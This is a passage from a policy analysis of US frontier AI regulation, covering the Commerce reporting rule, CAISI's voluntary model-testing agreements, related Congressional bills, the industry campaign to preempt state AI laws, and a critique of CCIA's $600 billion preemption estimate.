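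The Chamber came close to this argument in 2023. Quaadman warned agencies to respect the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic or political significance. Quaadman named the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but neither agency was in charge of the reporting. The Chamber's 2024 comment did not challenge BIS's authority, nor did CCIA's. Perhaps the two groups thought a challenge would fail, or preferred to use their influence on details they could change.

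BIS defended its authority by arguing that the defense industry would need frontier models. Manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, in devices that intercept signals and in cybersecurity software. BIS argued that the government therefore had to know how many companies were building the most capable models, whether the models worked reliably and whether an enemy could tamper with them. BIS also said the government had to prepare for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons.

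Much of this fits the statute reasonably well. If a missile manufacturer builds on a commercial model, the Pentagon has an obvious interest in how often the model fails. The link is looser for tests of whether a chatbot would help an amateur grow a pathogen, which concern public safety more than industrial supply. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, pointed out that part of the order relied on a Cold War defense law, even though broader worries such as discrimination and lost jobs drove the order. That is a fair criticism of the order as a whole, but section 4.2(a) dealt with security.

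The critics had a better case about how long the duty would last. The statute expressly mentions studies of industry, and while a survey like the one in January 2024 looks like part of a study, a standing duty to report every quarter looks more like regulation. But Congress also let the president require whatever reports seem "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the act, which is very broad language. The question seems never to have reached a court. The Center for AI Policy backed the rule, but its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to authorize the reporting explicitly.

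### How often, and how much work

Both associations objected mainly to companies having to report every quarter. The Chamber wanted reports once a year. CCIA would have accepted once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30. BIS had chosen the quarterly schedule to get timely information, and argued that fixed dates would help companies plan.

Both associations also thought that BIS had underestimated the work. BIS expected new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The Chamber, after surveying its members, said that a company would have to involve its lawyers and the teams that run its data centers, build its models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing. This is believable, and 83 hours a quarter does seem low for so many teams, but neither association offered its own figure. The Chamber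 also treated 333 hours as the most BIS expected from any company, when it is an average for 15 companies. If there were five, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each.

If BIS underestimated the reporting time by a factor of ten, each of 15 companies would spend about 3,330 hours a year, the work of fewer than two full-time employees. That is a small expense for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, though some of those hours would come from safety testers who have more urgent work.

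Less frequent reports would have disadvantaged the government more than the associations acknowledged. In the example above, BIS would have received the test results 45 days after release under quarterly reporting. With reports every January and July and 60 days to answer, as CCIA proposed, it would have waited five and a half months. With a single report each July, it would have waited more than ten months, and the developer might well have released another model by then. An annual report combined with immediate notice of alarming test results would have saved companies work and given officials more information, but neither association suggested it.

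### Duplication, secrecy and the threshold

On duplication, CCIA and the Chamber both asked whether a company would have to keep describing a cluster it had already reported. CCIA wanted companies to be able to just confirm that the cluster was still running. BIS had apparently intended something similar, since its introduction to the rule said that companies with no changes could make "a simple notification to that effect". But the text of the regulation provided a short form only for companies with no covered activities. The associations had found a real drafting problem that BIS could have fixed with one sentence.

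BIS and the associations agreed that disclosing the reported information would be dangerous. BIS called it "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act already forbade officials to disclose it unless the president decided that keeping it secret would harm national defense. CCIA and the Chamber wanted the rule to add an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. The exemption would probably have changed little, since FOIA already protects confidential business information, but it would have had no downside for the government.

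CCIA's more important request was for better security. It asked BIS to publish its security procedures and to collect no more information than it needed. Companies would have sent their quarterly notices by ordinary email, and BIS had not yet explained how they should send the answers to its questions. Those answers would have included test results and descriptions of how each company guarded its model weights, so a spy who broke into BIS's collection could have learned about the defenses of every leading American developer.

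Neither association objected to the 10^26 threshold itself. CCIA asked for a consistent way to count operations, based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, a group that leading AI developers set up. BIS had counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, since a company that counted them as one could have halved its total. The rule left other points unclear, including whether training a model and later refining it was one training run or two. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to refine it would exceed the threshold only if the two counted as one run. CCIA asked BIS to list the activities that did not count.

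BIS had taken its compute thresholds from the order, and it promised to update them as the technology changed. Compute suited BIS's purpose because the agency wanted to hear about plans six months ahead, before anyone could have tested the model. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, warned that centralized reporting could discourage people from taking part in open-source projects and sharing improvements, and it asked BIS to adjust the requirements for open-source models.

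CCIA also asked for an open consultation on the first version of the questionnaire and on later changes. The rule named the subjects but let BIS write the questions later, so companies were commenting on a form they had not seen. CCIA accepted that BIS would need some flexibility as threats evolved. That conflicts somewhat with its request, because a long consultation could delay questions about a new kind of attack for months.

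### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. NetChoice celebrated the decision. The revocation removed the instruction that BIS had been carrying out but left the Defense Production Act unchanged.

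AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not final in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which is based on a copy from November 2024. There is no sign that Commerce issued a final version. Agencies normally respond to comments when they publish a final rule, so CCIA and the Chamber seem never to have received a formal answer to their requests.

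## Keeping federal model testing voluntary while giving it a basis in law

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the effort to compel reports on safety tests, but the government kept testing frontier models with their developers' consent. BSA, ITI, TechNet and CCIA have all endorsed bills that would give this voluntary testing a basis in law. Searches of public sources found no such endorsement from the US Chamber of Commerce or NetChoice.

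### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the institute's testing program followed the example of safety institutes in Britain and the European Union. In February 2024 the institute started a consortium of more than 200 companies, trade groups, advocacy groups and other organizations to help it write guidelines. That August it announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

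Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, dropping "safety" from its name, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The testing continued. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The total seems to include tests done both before and after release, but NIST didn't give separate figures or name the models.

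CAISI does this work on a small budget. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Software & Information Industry Association, another trade group, says Britain's institute has ten times CAISI's staff and funding. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

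### What happens in a test

CAISI's testers concentrate on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. Testers need those systems to check whether a model can reproduce a secret method of attack, because they cannot type the secret into an ordinary computer.

NIST says that developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. Suppose testers ask the imaginary model from the first section to break into a practice network 100 times. With its safeguards on, it refuses 95 times and succeeds four times. With them off, it succeeds 70 times. The first result shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, while the second shows what someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a way around the refusals. Testers who had only the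 version with safeguards could badly underestimate the danger, and NIST did not say how often testers were in that position.

After the tests, CAISI shares its findings and the developer decides what to fix. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". A company breaks no federal law by declining to sign an agreement, or by signing one and then releasing a model that CAISI found could attack a power grid. NIST has not said whether any developer has withheld a model or ignored a serious finding.

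### What the Future of AI Innovation Act would change

CAISI exists at the Commerce Department's discretion, and a later secretary could close it as easily as Lutnick renamed it. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, tried to establish the institute in law in 2024 with the Future of AI Innovation Act. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that July, and the House Science Committee approved a companion, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, in September, but Congress enacted neither.

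Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on February 26, 2026. The new version reflects the AI Action Plan and the center's "pro-innovation rebranding", according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026). The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give NIST 90 days to establish the center, which would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The center would assess systems using information that was already public or that companies chose to provide.

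The bill lists 17 functions for the center. Some are close to its present work, such as supporting red-team tests and examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop biological or chemical weapons, while others are far from it, such as listing the occupations in which the country most needs to train workers. A center with $10 million would have to divide its staff among all of them, and the list does not prioritize testing frontier models before release.

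A separate part of the bill would have NIST and the Energy Department run a testing program with the national laboratories. The program would give makers of foundation models (general models that others can adapt to many tasks) "the opportunity to voluntarily test" their models. It would prioritize security weaknesses, including models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, and would end after seven years.

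Two clauses in the bill keep testing voluntary. One gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority in running the center. Under the other, nothing in the testing program requires anyone to disclose information. OpenAI and its competitors would be as free to refuse a test under the bill as they are now.

The confidentiality rules might leave officials with less information than they have now. When a company marks material it has provided as confidential, only the company and the center may see it. Other agencies could receive information from the center only after it had been aggregated and anonymized. Yet CAISI's current tests can involve evaluators from across the government, and anonymized data would be of little use to officials preparing for a specific dangerous model. In the joint testing program, the rules would limit access to the company and NIST, even though the Energy Department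 would help run the tests. The clause may not apply to the testers' own results, but Congress would do well to make that explicit.

The House has its own version, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which its Science Committee approved 29 to 0 in June 2026. Roll Call reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he would support more funding. The Great American AI Act, a broader bill, would authorize $100 million a year, according to the legal research group LawAI.

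The text prepared for the June vote also provides for a study by the commerce secretary, with recommendations on "any additional authority the Center should have". The House Science Committee (2026) therefore left open the possibility of CAISI needing more authority later.

### Which associations endorsed it

The associations' campaign began with an April 2024 letter asking Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work. BSA and four nonprofits organized the letter, and more than 80 companies, universities and other organizations signed it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of the organizers.

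ITI then worked with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, on two letters asking Congress to authorize the institute itself. BSA signed the first, in July 2024, and both BSA and TechNet signed the second, on October 21. In the October letter, ITI and ARI (2024) asked congressional leaders to pass a law by the end of the year. They wanted the institute to focus on research and on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation" of AI systems, and warned that other countries might otherwise set the rules.

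The October signatories disagreed about many other issues, including licensing. Microsoft had supported licensing and IBM had opposed it, but both signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. So did the Center for AI Policy, which had urged Congress to adopt the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing plan. Supporters of licensing could see the institute as a first step, while opponents could see it as a reason to go no further. The signatures are therefore good evidence of support for testing, but they don't reliably show whether the signatories thought it should be mandatory. CCIA, NetChoice and the Chamber did not sign, although Google, Meta and Amazon belonged to NetChoice.

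The associations that endorsed the bills differed in how much they said about testing. TechNet backed both 2024 bills and singled out the institute's work on measuring frontier AI and on methods of testing it. ITI endorsed the House bill. BSA's *Committee Action on AI Builds on Efforts to Date* (2024) listed codifying the institute's work among the "commonsense and bipartisan opportunities" before Congress. It also repeated BSA's request for mandatory impact assessments, so in 2024 BSA was asking for legal duties on high-risk uses and voluntary testing of models.

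BSA praised the 2026 bill's "US-government-led AI evaluation standards" in a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. TechNet's chief executive, Linda Moore, said in the same release that the bill and another on AI education would help the country "lead responsibly". CCIA (2026) expressed support on March 16, commending the bill's provisions on research, standards and cooperation between industry and government, but did not mention CAISI or the testing of unreleased models. The committee's release does not mention ITI, but ITI asked Congress in June to codify CAISI and increase its funding.

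BSA was more explicit in May, when CAISI announced its new agreements. BSA (2026) called the center "the right institutional home" for this work and said it should bring companies together "on a voluntary basis". It also argued that the federal government should lead the evaluation of frontier models because national security was at stake, which helps its case against state rules. Federal leadership makes sense here, since a state agency is unlikely to have classified computers or staff who know how weapons work.

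The Chamber's position is harder to establish. The day before the Senate committee voted in 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to the committee's leaders in support of several other bills on the agenda but left this one out. The letter again asked Congress to review existing laws first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026) calls on policymakers to rely on "existing laws and voluntary standards". Voluntary testing would fit that approach well, so the Chamber may have left the bill out only because it had other priorities.

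NetChoice has been more skeptical of this kind of work. In *Comment for the Record*, its policy director, Hedger (2025), suggested that the White House review and perhaps formally withdraw a list of projects left over from Biden's executive order, including NIST's guidance on evaluating AI capabilities and its guidelines for red-team tests. Hedger allowed for replacing such policies as well as dropping them, which falls short of opposing federal testing.

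### The argument for standards before rules

The associations prefer voluntary testing partly because they think the government should learn to measure AI before regulating it. Strayer made part of this argument for ITI in 2023 by asking for research into testing methods. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) said in comments on NIST's outline for a testing standard that it strongly supported "industry-led" and "consensus-based" standards.

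Measurement is difficult because the result depends on how the test is run. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network on 10 percent of its attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A law that banned models with a success rate above 50 percent would allow this one if testers counted single attempts and ban it if they counted sets of ten. Better software tools or a longer time limit could change the result again. The higher figure may be more realistic, since an attacker can usually try many times, but someone has to choose which figure to use and defend that choice. If Congress wrote a number into law too early, developers might spend years preparing for a bad test.

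Supporters of voluntary testing can also argue that NIST gets good access because it does not regulate. An engineer may talk more freely about a model's weaknesses to a scientist than to someone who can impose a fine. The versions without safeguards that companies have given NIST are some evidence for this. A company that had to submit a model by law might provide only the version it planned to sell, answer only the required questions and communicate through its lawyers. A statute could require access to the version without safeguards, but it would be harder to require engineers to be helpful.

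As in the 2023 debate over licensing, these reasons support postponing pass marks more strongly than they support letting developers skip the tests. Testers would probably improve their methods faster if they saw every frontier model, including those whose developers had something to hide. BSA itself credits CAISI with the "expertise and track record" to evaluate models for national security risks, which makes it hard to argue that developers should be excused because the science is immature.

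The argument also needs a way to decide when the standards are good enough, and none of the associations' endorsements includes one. The Senate bill calls for a review within three years of the testing program's start, but the review would measure how well the program encouraged collaboration and how it affected the use of AI. Officials would not have to find out whether the tests had caught dangerous abilities, whether developers had fixed them, or which models officials had never seen. Consensus can also be slow when companies must agree on a test of their own models. Without a deadline or a required level of accuracy, the standards could be called unready indefinitely.

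### What a developer can choose

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer of the imaginary model could give CAISI access on day 50 of the 60 days before release, leaving ten days for testing. The developer could also provide an early version and finish training the model afterward, or allow tests of the model's hacking skills but not of biology. CAISI could object and perhaps refuse to test on those terms, but the company would face no legal penalty for insisting on them. Customers might then conclude more from a good test result than the testing supports.

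The public record cannot show how often anything like this happens. Forty evaluations is a respectable number for a small center, but it means little unless we know how many frontier models developers finished in the same period. The number of developers with announced agreements rose from two to five in nearly two years, which is real progress without a statute and under two administrations with very different attitudes to AI safety. But CAISI had no announced agreement with Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI for about 20 months after its first two. Google, Microsoft and Meta had all signed the October 2024 letter asking Congress for testing before release, and Meta appears in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement. Some of these companies may have shared models informally, and NIST called the May agreements "expanded" collaborations.

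CAISI can do some testing without a developer's permission. It can test a released model as any customer would, and it can download a model whose developer publishes the weights. If a developer refuses to take part, CAISI mainly loses time with the model before release and access to the version without safeguards. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, the weeks before release may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because defenders can use them to fix those flaws.

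CAISI could improve the system while keeping participation voluntary by publishing more about its testing. For each model it tested, it could list when access began, which version it received and whether the developer had ruled out any tests. It could leave out the findings, so attackers would learn little. Customers and Congress could then see which companies cooperated fully and judge the voluntary system on that record. The associations did not ask for such a list in their endorsements.

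Secrecy also keeps outsiders from catching mistakes in the tests themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the framework in President Trump's June 2026 executive order because the director of the National Security Agency both helps set a classified standard for models' hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. The federation recommends using independent assessors with security clearances, drawn from research centers that do not depend on developers for money. The same approach could work for CAISI's classified tests.

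Some in the industry also worry about voluntary programs that companies dare not refuse. Hedger criticized the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration collected in 2023, arguing that the government had used its "enormous leverage" to make companies adopt its policies. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly asked whether officials might use early access under the June order to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. A developer that sells to federal agencies or needs export licenses has good reason to keep officials happy.

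The Senate bill would do little to ease that worry. It denies NIST's director new enforcement powers but leaves every other official's powers unchanged, including those of the Commerce Department officials who run export controls. A statute that required access and specified what officials could do with the results might protect developers better than a voluntary agreement does. But it would also take away their right to refuse, and four of the six associations have so far endorsed bills that would preserve that right.

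## The campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws

While Congress debated how to keep testing voluntary, states began to impose requirements that federal law did not. In 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53, which requires developers of frontier models to assess safety, publish safety documents and report incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and planned to amend it to match California's more closely, according to BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026). Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring independent third-party audits of some large frontier developers, according to CCIA's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026).

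Federal preemption therefore affects testing even when a proposal doesn't mention testing. If Congress preempted the three state laws without replacing them, the developer of the hypothetical model from the first section would have no legal duty to assess the model, publish a safety plan or admit an auditor. Only a voluntary agreement with CAISI would remain, if the developer had signed one.

Just Security describes preemption as the industry's fallback. Companies first argued that existing laws already covered AI. States disagreed, and 38 of them adopted nearly 100 measures, which the industry then asked Congress to override. That account fits ITI and the Chamber, which had both asked Congress in 2023 to review existing law first. It fits BSA less well, because BSA was already asking for new federal duties that year. But by the end of 2025 all six associations wanted federal preemption,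 although they had never all endorsed even voluntary testing.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing their AI regulations for ten years. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that mainly concern matters other than the budget. To fit the moratorium within that rule, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied it to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which helps states extend internet service. A state that wanted additional BEAD money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

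The amount of money a state would risk was disputed. The bill added $500 million to the program, an average of $10 million per state. But the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that Cruz's wording probably put all $42.5 billion at stake, an average of $850 million per state. Few governors could give up that much to keep a popular law, though one might give up $10 million.

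The Chamber organized the largest show of support. In a June 9 letter to Senate leaders, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 100 state and local business groups said they "strongly support" the moratorium. National groups for meat companies, oil producers and makers of food equipment also signed. None of the other five associations signed the letter, but three backed the idea separately. NetChoice told senators that a pause would let startups work on their products instead of on 50 sets of rules. CCIA published an article on how much money preemption would save the government. TechNet applauded a later compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee.

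BSA was noncommittal on the moratorium, which it described as an attempt to prevent "a worst-case scenario" of conflicting and unworkable state laws. BSA (2025) supported national standards but never said that the Senate should pass the moratorium. Searches of public sources found no statement from ITI about it.

The opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The moratorium's breadth helps explain why so many officials opposed it. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group, had counted at least 200 state laws the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars. A governor with no opinion about frontier models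 could still have opposed the moratorium to protect one of those laws.

Blackburn worried that the moratorium would block state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some of those laws, but the deal collapsed during the final votes. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision. The count therefore overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle, since some presumably voted for removal because they expected the moratorium to fail anyway.

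### Executive Order 14365

Supporters next hoped to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and that failed too. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law, so in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* Trump told several agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
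- The commerce secretary would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose any BEAD money not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

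Of these, the FCC's task bears most directly on frontier safety, because a national disclosure standard could displace California's requirement to publish safety documents. NetChoice's *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork* described the task as "developing transparency rules", which slightly overstates it, because the commission only had to decide whether to adopt a standard.

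NetChoice applauded the order, and TechNet called it "an important step". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended Trump but said it was essential for Congress to make the policy permanent. BSA (2025) welcomed the order's emphasis on a national approach and its request for draft legislation, but did not comment on the lawsuits or the broadband money. The day before the order, ITI had written to ask Trump and Congress for a "clear, preemptive national framework", according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025). We found no CCIA statement on the order, but in January CCIA signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

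Five organizations of state and local officials defended their members' work in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), pointing to bipartisan laws that protect children and support workers. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, made the legal objection in the group's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025) that an executive order "can't wipe out enacted state laws".

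Seven months later NetChoice said much the same about the FTC's part of the order, in comments on a draft policy statement the FTC had published on July 1, 2026. NetChoice (2026) pointed out that such a statement lacks the force of law and that the FTC's ban on deception contains no preemption clause. It said a company that relied on the statement in a state court "would find itself without a viable defense". It added that when the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, a NetChoice member, against Colorado's AI law, the department made constitutional arguments but did not argue preemption. These comments are good evidence of the order's limits because NetChoice had strong reason to want the order to work.

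NetChoice also warned that, under the draft, the FTC might treat a model's undisclosed guardrails as deceptive "suppression of accuracy", even when they stop the model from helping with a cyberattack. Developers relieved of state rules could then face federal penalties for adding safeguards. NetChoice asked for a safe harbor for good-faith efforts to prevent harm.

### The White House framework of March 2026

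On March 20, 2026, the White House responded to Trump's request for draft legislation with four pages of recommendations to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to consumers and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". That restriction would presumably end the duties in California, New York and Illinois, which all apply to companies because of the models they develop.

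The administration proposed no federal duty to test, audit or report in place of state AI laws, and it asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI. Its closest proposal was a request that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models, partly by consulting developers. It also wanted to stop states from penalizing a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct involving the developer's model. Read literally, this would protect a developer that skipped its safety tests, even if a criminal then used its model to shut down a hospital's network.

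The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) applauded the idea of a single national framework, and NetChoice commended the administration for understanding "what is at stake", according to MLex's *NetChoice says Trump's AI framework will help US 'win the future'* (2026). TechNet thanked the administration and said it favored a focus on high-risk uses and national security, science-based standards from NIST, and no patchwork of conflicting state laws.

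CCIA was less enthusiastic about the framework. Its president, Matt Schruers, warned that an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". CCIA did not say which part concerned it (CCIA, 2026). The most likely candidates are the proposals on children, which include age checks, since CCIA has sued states over rules for online platforms. Searches found no response from ITI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center called the framework "light on protection" in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026).

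BSA welcomed several parts, including better tools for testing and evaluating AI. But in its *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026), Espinel urged Congress to follow a narrower plan BSA had published two months earlier.

### "Preempt With Precision"

BSA's plan, by its chief lobbyist Craig Albright, proposes that when Congress sets a national approach for a specific AI issue, federal law should displace only state laws on "the same issue". If Congress legislated only on frontier safety, a state could still regulate hiring software. Albright presented this partly as a way to get a bill passed, since lawmakers who cannot agree on everything might agree on one subject at a time.

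Albright gave the example of frontier safety, where Congress could place "clear, mandatory obligations" on developers whose models pose certain risks. These developers would have to write a safety framework and disclose relevant information about it, roughly as California and New York already required. Congress could also set voluntary expectations for further disclosure and protect companies that met them from state transparency rules. No other response from the associations to the moratorium, the order or the framework named a specific duty that frontier developers should accept in exchange for preemption.

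The proposals differ greatly in what states would lose and what developers would owe in return.

| Proposal | State rules displaced | New federal duty for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most rules on AI, for ten years | None |
| Cruz-Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Rules on AI with some exemptions, for five years | None |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None directly, but states risk lawsuits and lost funding | None, though the FCC would consider a disclosure standard |
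| BSA's plan, January 2026 | Rules on any issue that Congress addresses | A safety framework and disclosures about it |
| White House framework, March 2026 | All rules on AI development and unduly burdensome rules on its use | None |

BSA did not define "the same issue," and the definition would affect which state requirements survived. Suppose Congress required developers to publish a safety framework but did not mention audits. Illinois could keep its audit requirement if the issue were the disclosure of safety plans, but not if it were the safety of frontier models. In the second case, nobody outside a company would have to check whether it followed its published plan. A company that disliked audits would therefore have good reason to support a weak federal law and argue for the broader reading. Congress could prevent this by listing the state duties it meant to displace.

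BSA also broadened its requests during the year. In its July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, it asked for a single national standard covering both the development and the use of AI. The letter is consistent with the January principle only if Congress first legislates on both.

### What a patchwork costs

All six associations justify preemption by the cost of complying with different rules in different states. The Chamber made this argument most fully in its June 2025 letter, saying that companies want to sell one product nationwide and will therefore build it to satisfy the strictest states, so even people in states without AI rules get a more limited product. This is a reasonable complaint about self-government, since Texans cannot vote in California, but Texans also benefit if California makes a developer check whether its model can attack a power grid.

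The associations' favorite statistic, the number of state AI bills, is weaker evidence for preemption. The Chamber and TechNet both cited more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, and NetChoice warned in a press release of "more than 1000 regulations". CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted that year, based on data from July. About 88 percent of the bills had therefore not become law, so companies did not have to comply with them.

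The Chamber said the burden would fall hardest on small businesses. It reported that 25 percent of small business owners were not using AI tools because of "legal or compliance issues", but those issues could just as well be copyright or customer privacy as state AI laws. The Chamber's Crenshaw cited a more relevant figure, that 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. That figure measures concern rather than actual costs, and neither figure has much to do with frontier safety. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to the company that built the model, so a florist who uses a chatbot to answer customers has no obligations under it.

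Crenshaw also cited a projection that a California privacy rule on algorithms would cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. That is the cost of the rule itself, but preemption is supposed to save businesses the cost of having 50 different rules. If Congress enacted California's rule for the whole country, it would end the patchwork but increase businesses' total costs. The associations rarely separate the two costs, perhaps because their members want relief from both.

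Differences between state laws have probably been a small burden for frontier developers so far. Few companies are covered, all of them can afford lawyers, and New York set out to align its law with California's. A developer that must publish a safety framework in a third state can mostly reuse the one it has. But if ten states each required an audit and chose their own auditor, a developer might have to explain the same safety plan ten times and protect its secrets from ten sets of outsiders. The Illinois law is therefore better evidence for the associations' argument than the 1,000 bills.

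### CCIA's $600 billion

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), chief economist Trevor Wagener estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government from 2026 through 2035, with $39 billion coming from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from added tax revenue.

To estimate the tax revenue, Wagener began with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. In Wagener's estimate, this gain grows from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035 and totals about $3.24 trillion. Federal revenue has averaged 17.3 percent of GDP, and that share of $3.24 trillion is $561 billion.

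The multiplication is correct, but no step in it measures the effect of a state law. Penn Wharton had forecast AI's effect on the economy, using the spread of earlier technologies such as the web as a guide. Wagener relabeled the result as GDP "With Federal Preemption" and compared it with a baseline that included none of the gain. The estimate thus assumes that without preemption AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years. In the text, Wagener claims only that adoption "would likely slow significantly". In March 2026, when no preemption law was in force, CCIA itself reported that about two in five American adults were using generative AI at work and were 15 percent more productive on average.

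A better calculation would multiply the $561 billion by the share of AI's gains that state laws would prevent. If they prevented a quarter, preemption would bring in about $140 billion; if a tenth, $56 billion; if 1 percent, less than $6 billion. If state laws instead delayed every gain nationwide by a year, each year's revenue would arrive a year late, and the government would lose roughly the final year's $114 billion. Wagener gives no evidence for choosing any of these figures, and Wagener's calculation does not account for the 131 enacted laws.

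Wagener called the estimate conservative because other forecasters expect AI to add much more to GDP. That may make it cautious about the size of AI's benefits, but it doesn't justify crediting all of them to preemption. Penn Wharton was more careful with its own forecast, saying it was premature to project AI's effect on the federal budget and tentatively suggesting that AI as a whole could reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, according to Knowledge at Wharton. CCIA credited preemption alone with 50 percent more than that.

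The tax rate is also uncertain. New income is not always taxed at the average rate, partly because the government taxes wages more heavily than profits. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reported a Yale team's finding that a slow AI boost to growth would barely change federal revenue in 2030, while rapid growth would add $216 billion. Wagener's 2030 figure of $47 billion is possible but far from assured.

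The estimate of $39 billion in savings from cheaper contracts depends on another unsupported number. Wagener assumed that preemption would increase AI use by 20 percent at the firms that sell professional services to the government, and multiplied this by the 15 percent productivity gain to get a saving of 3 percent on the roughly $1.3 trillion the government would spend on those services over the decade. The calculation is right only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it, a 20 percent increase adds eight, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. Firms would also have to pass the entire saving on to the government in lower prices.

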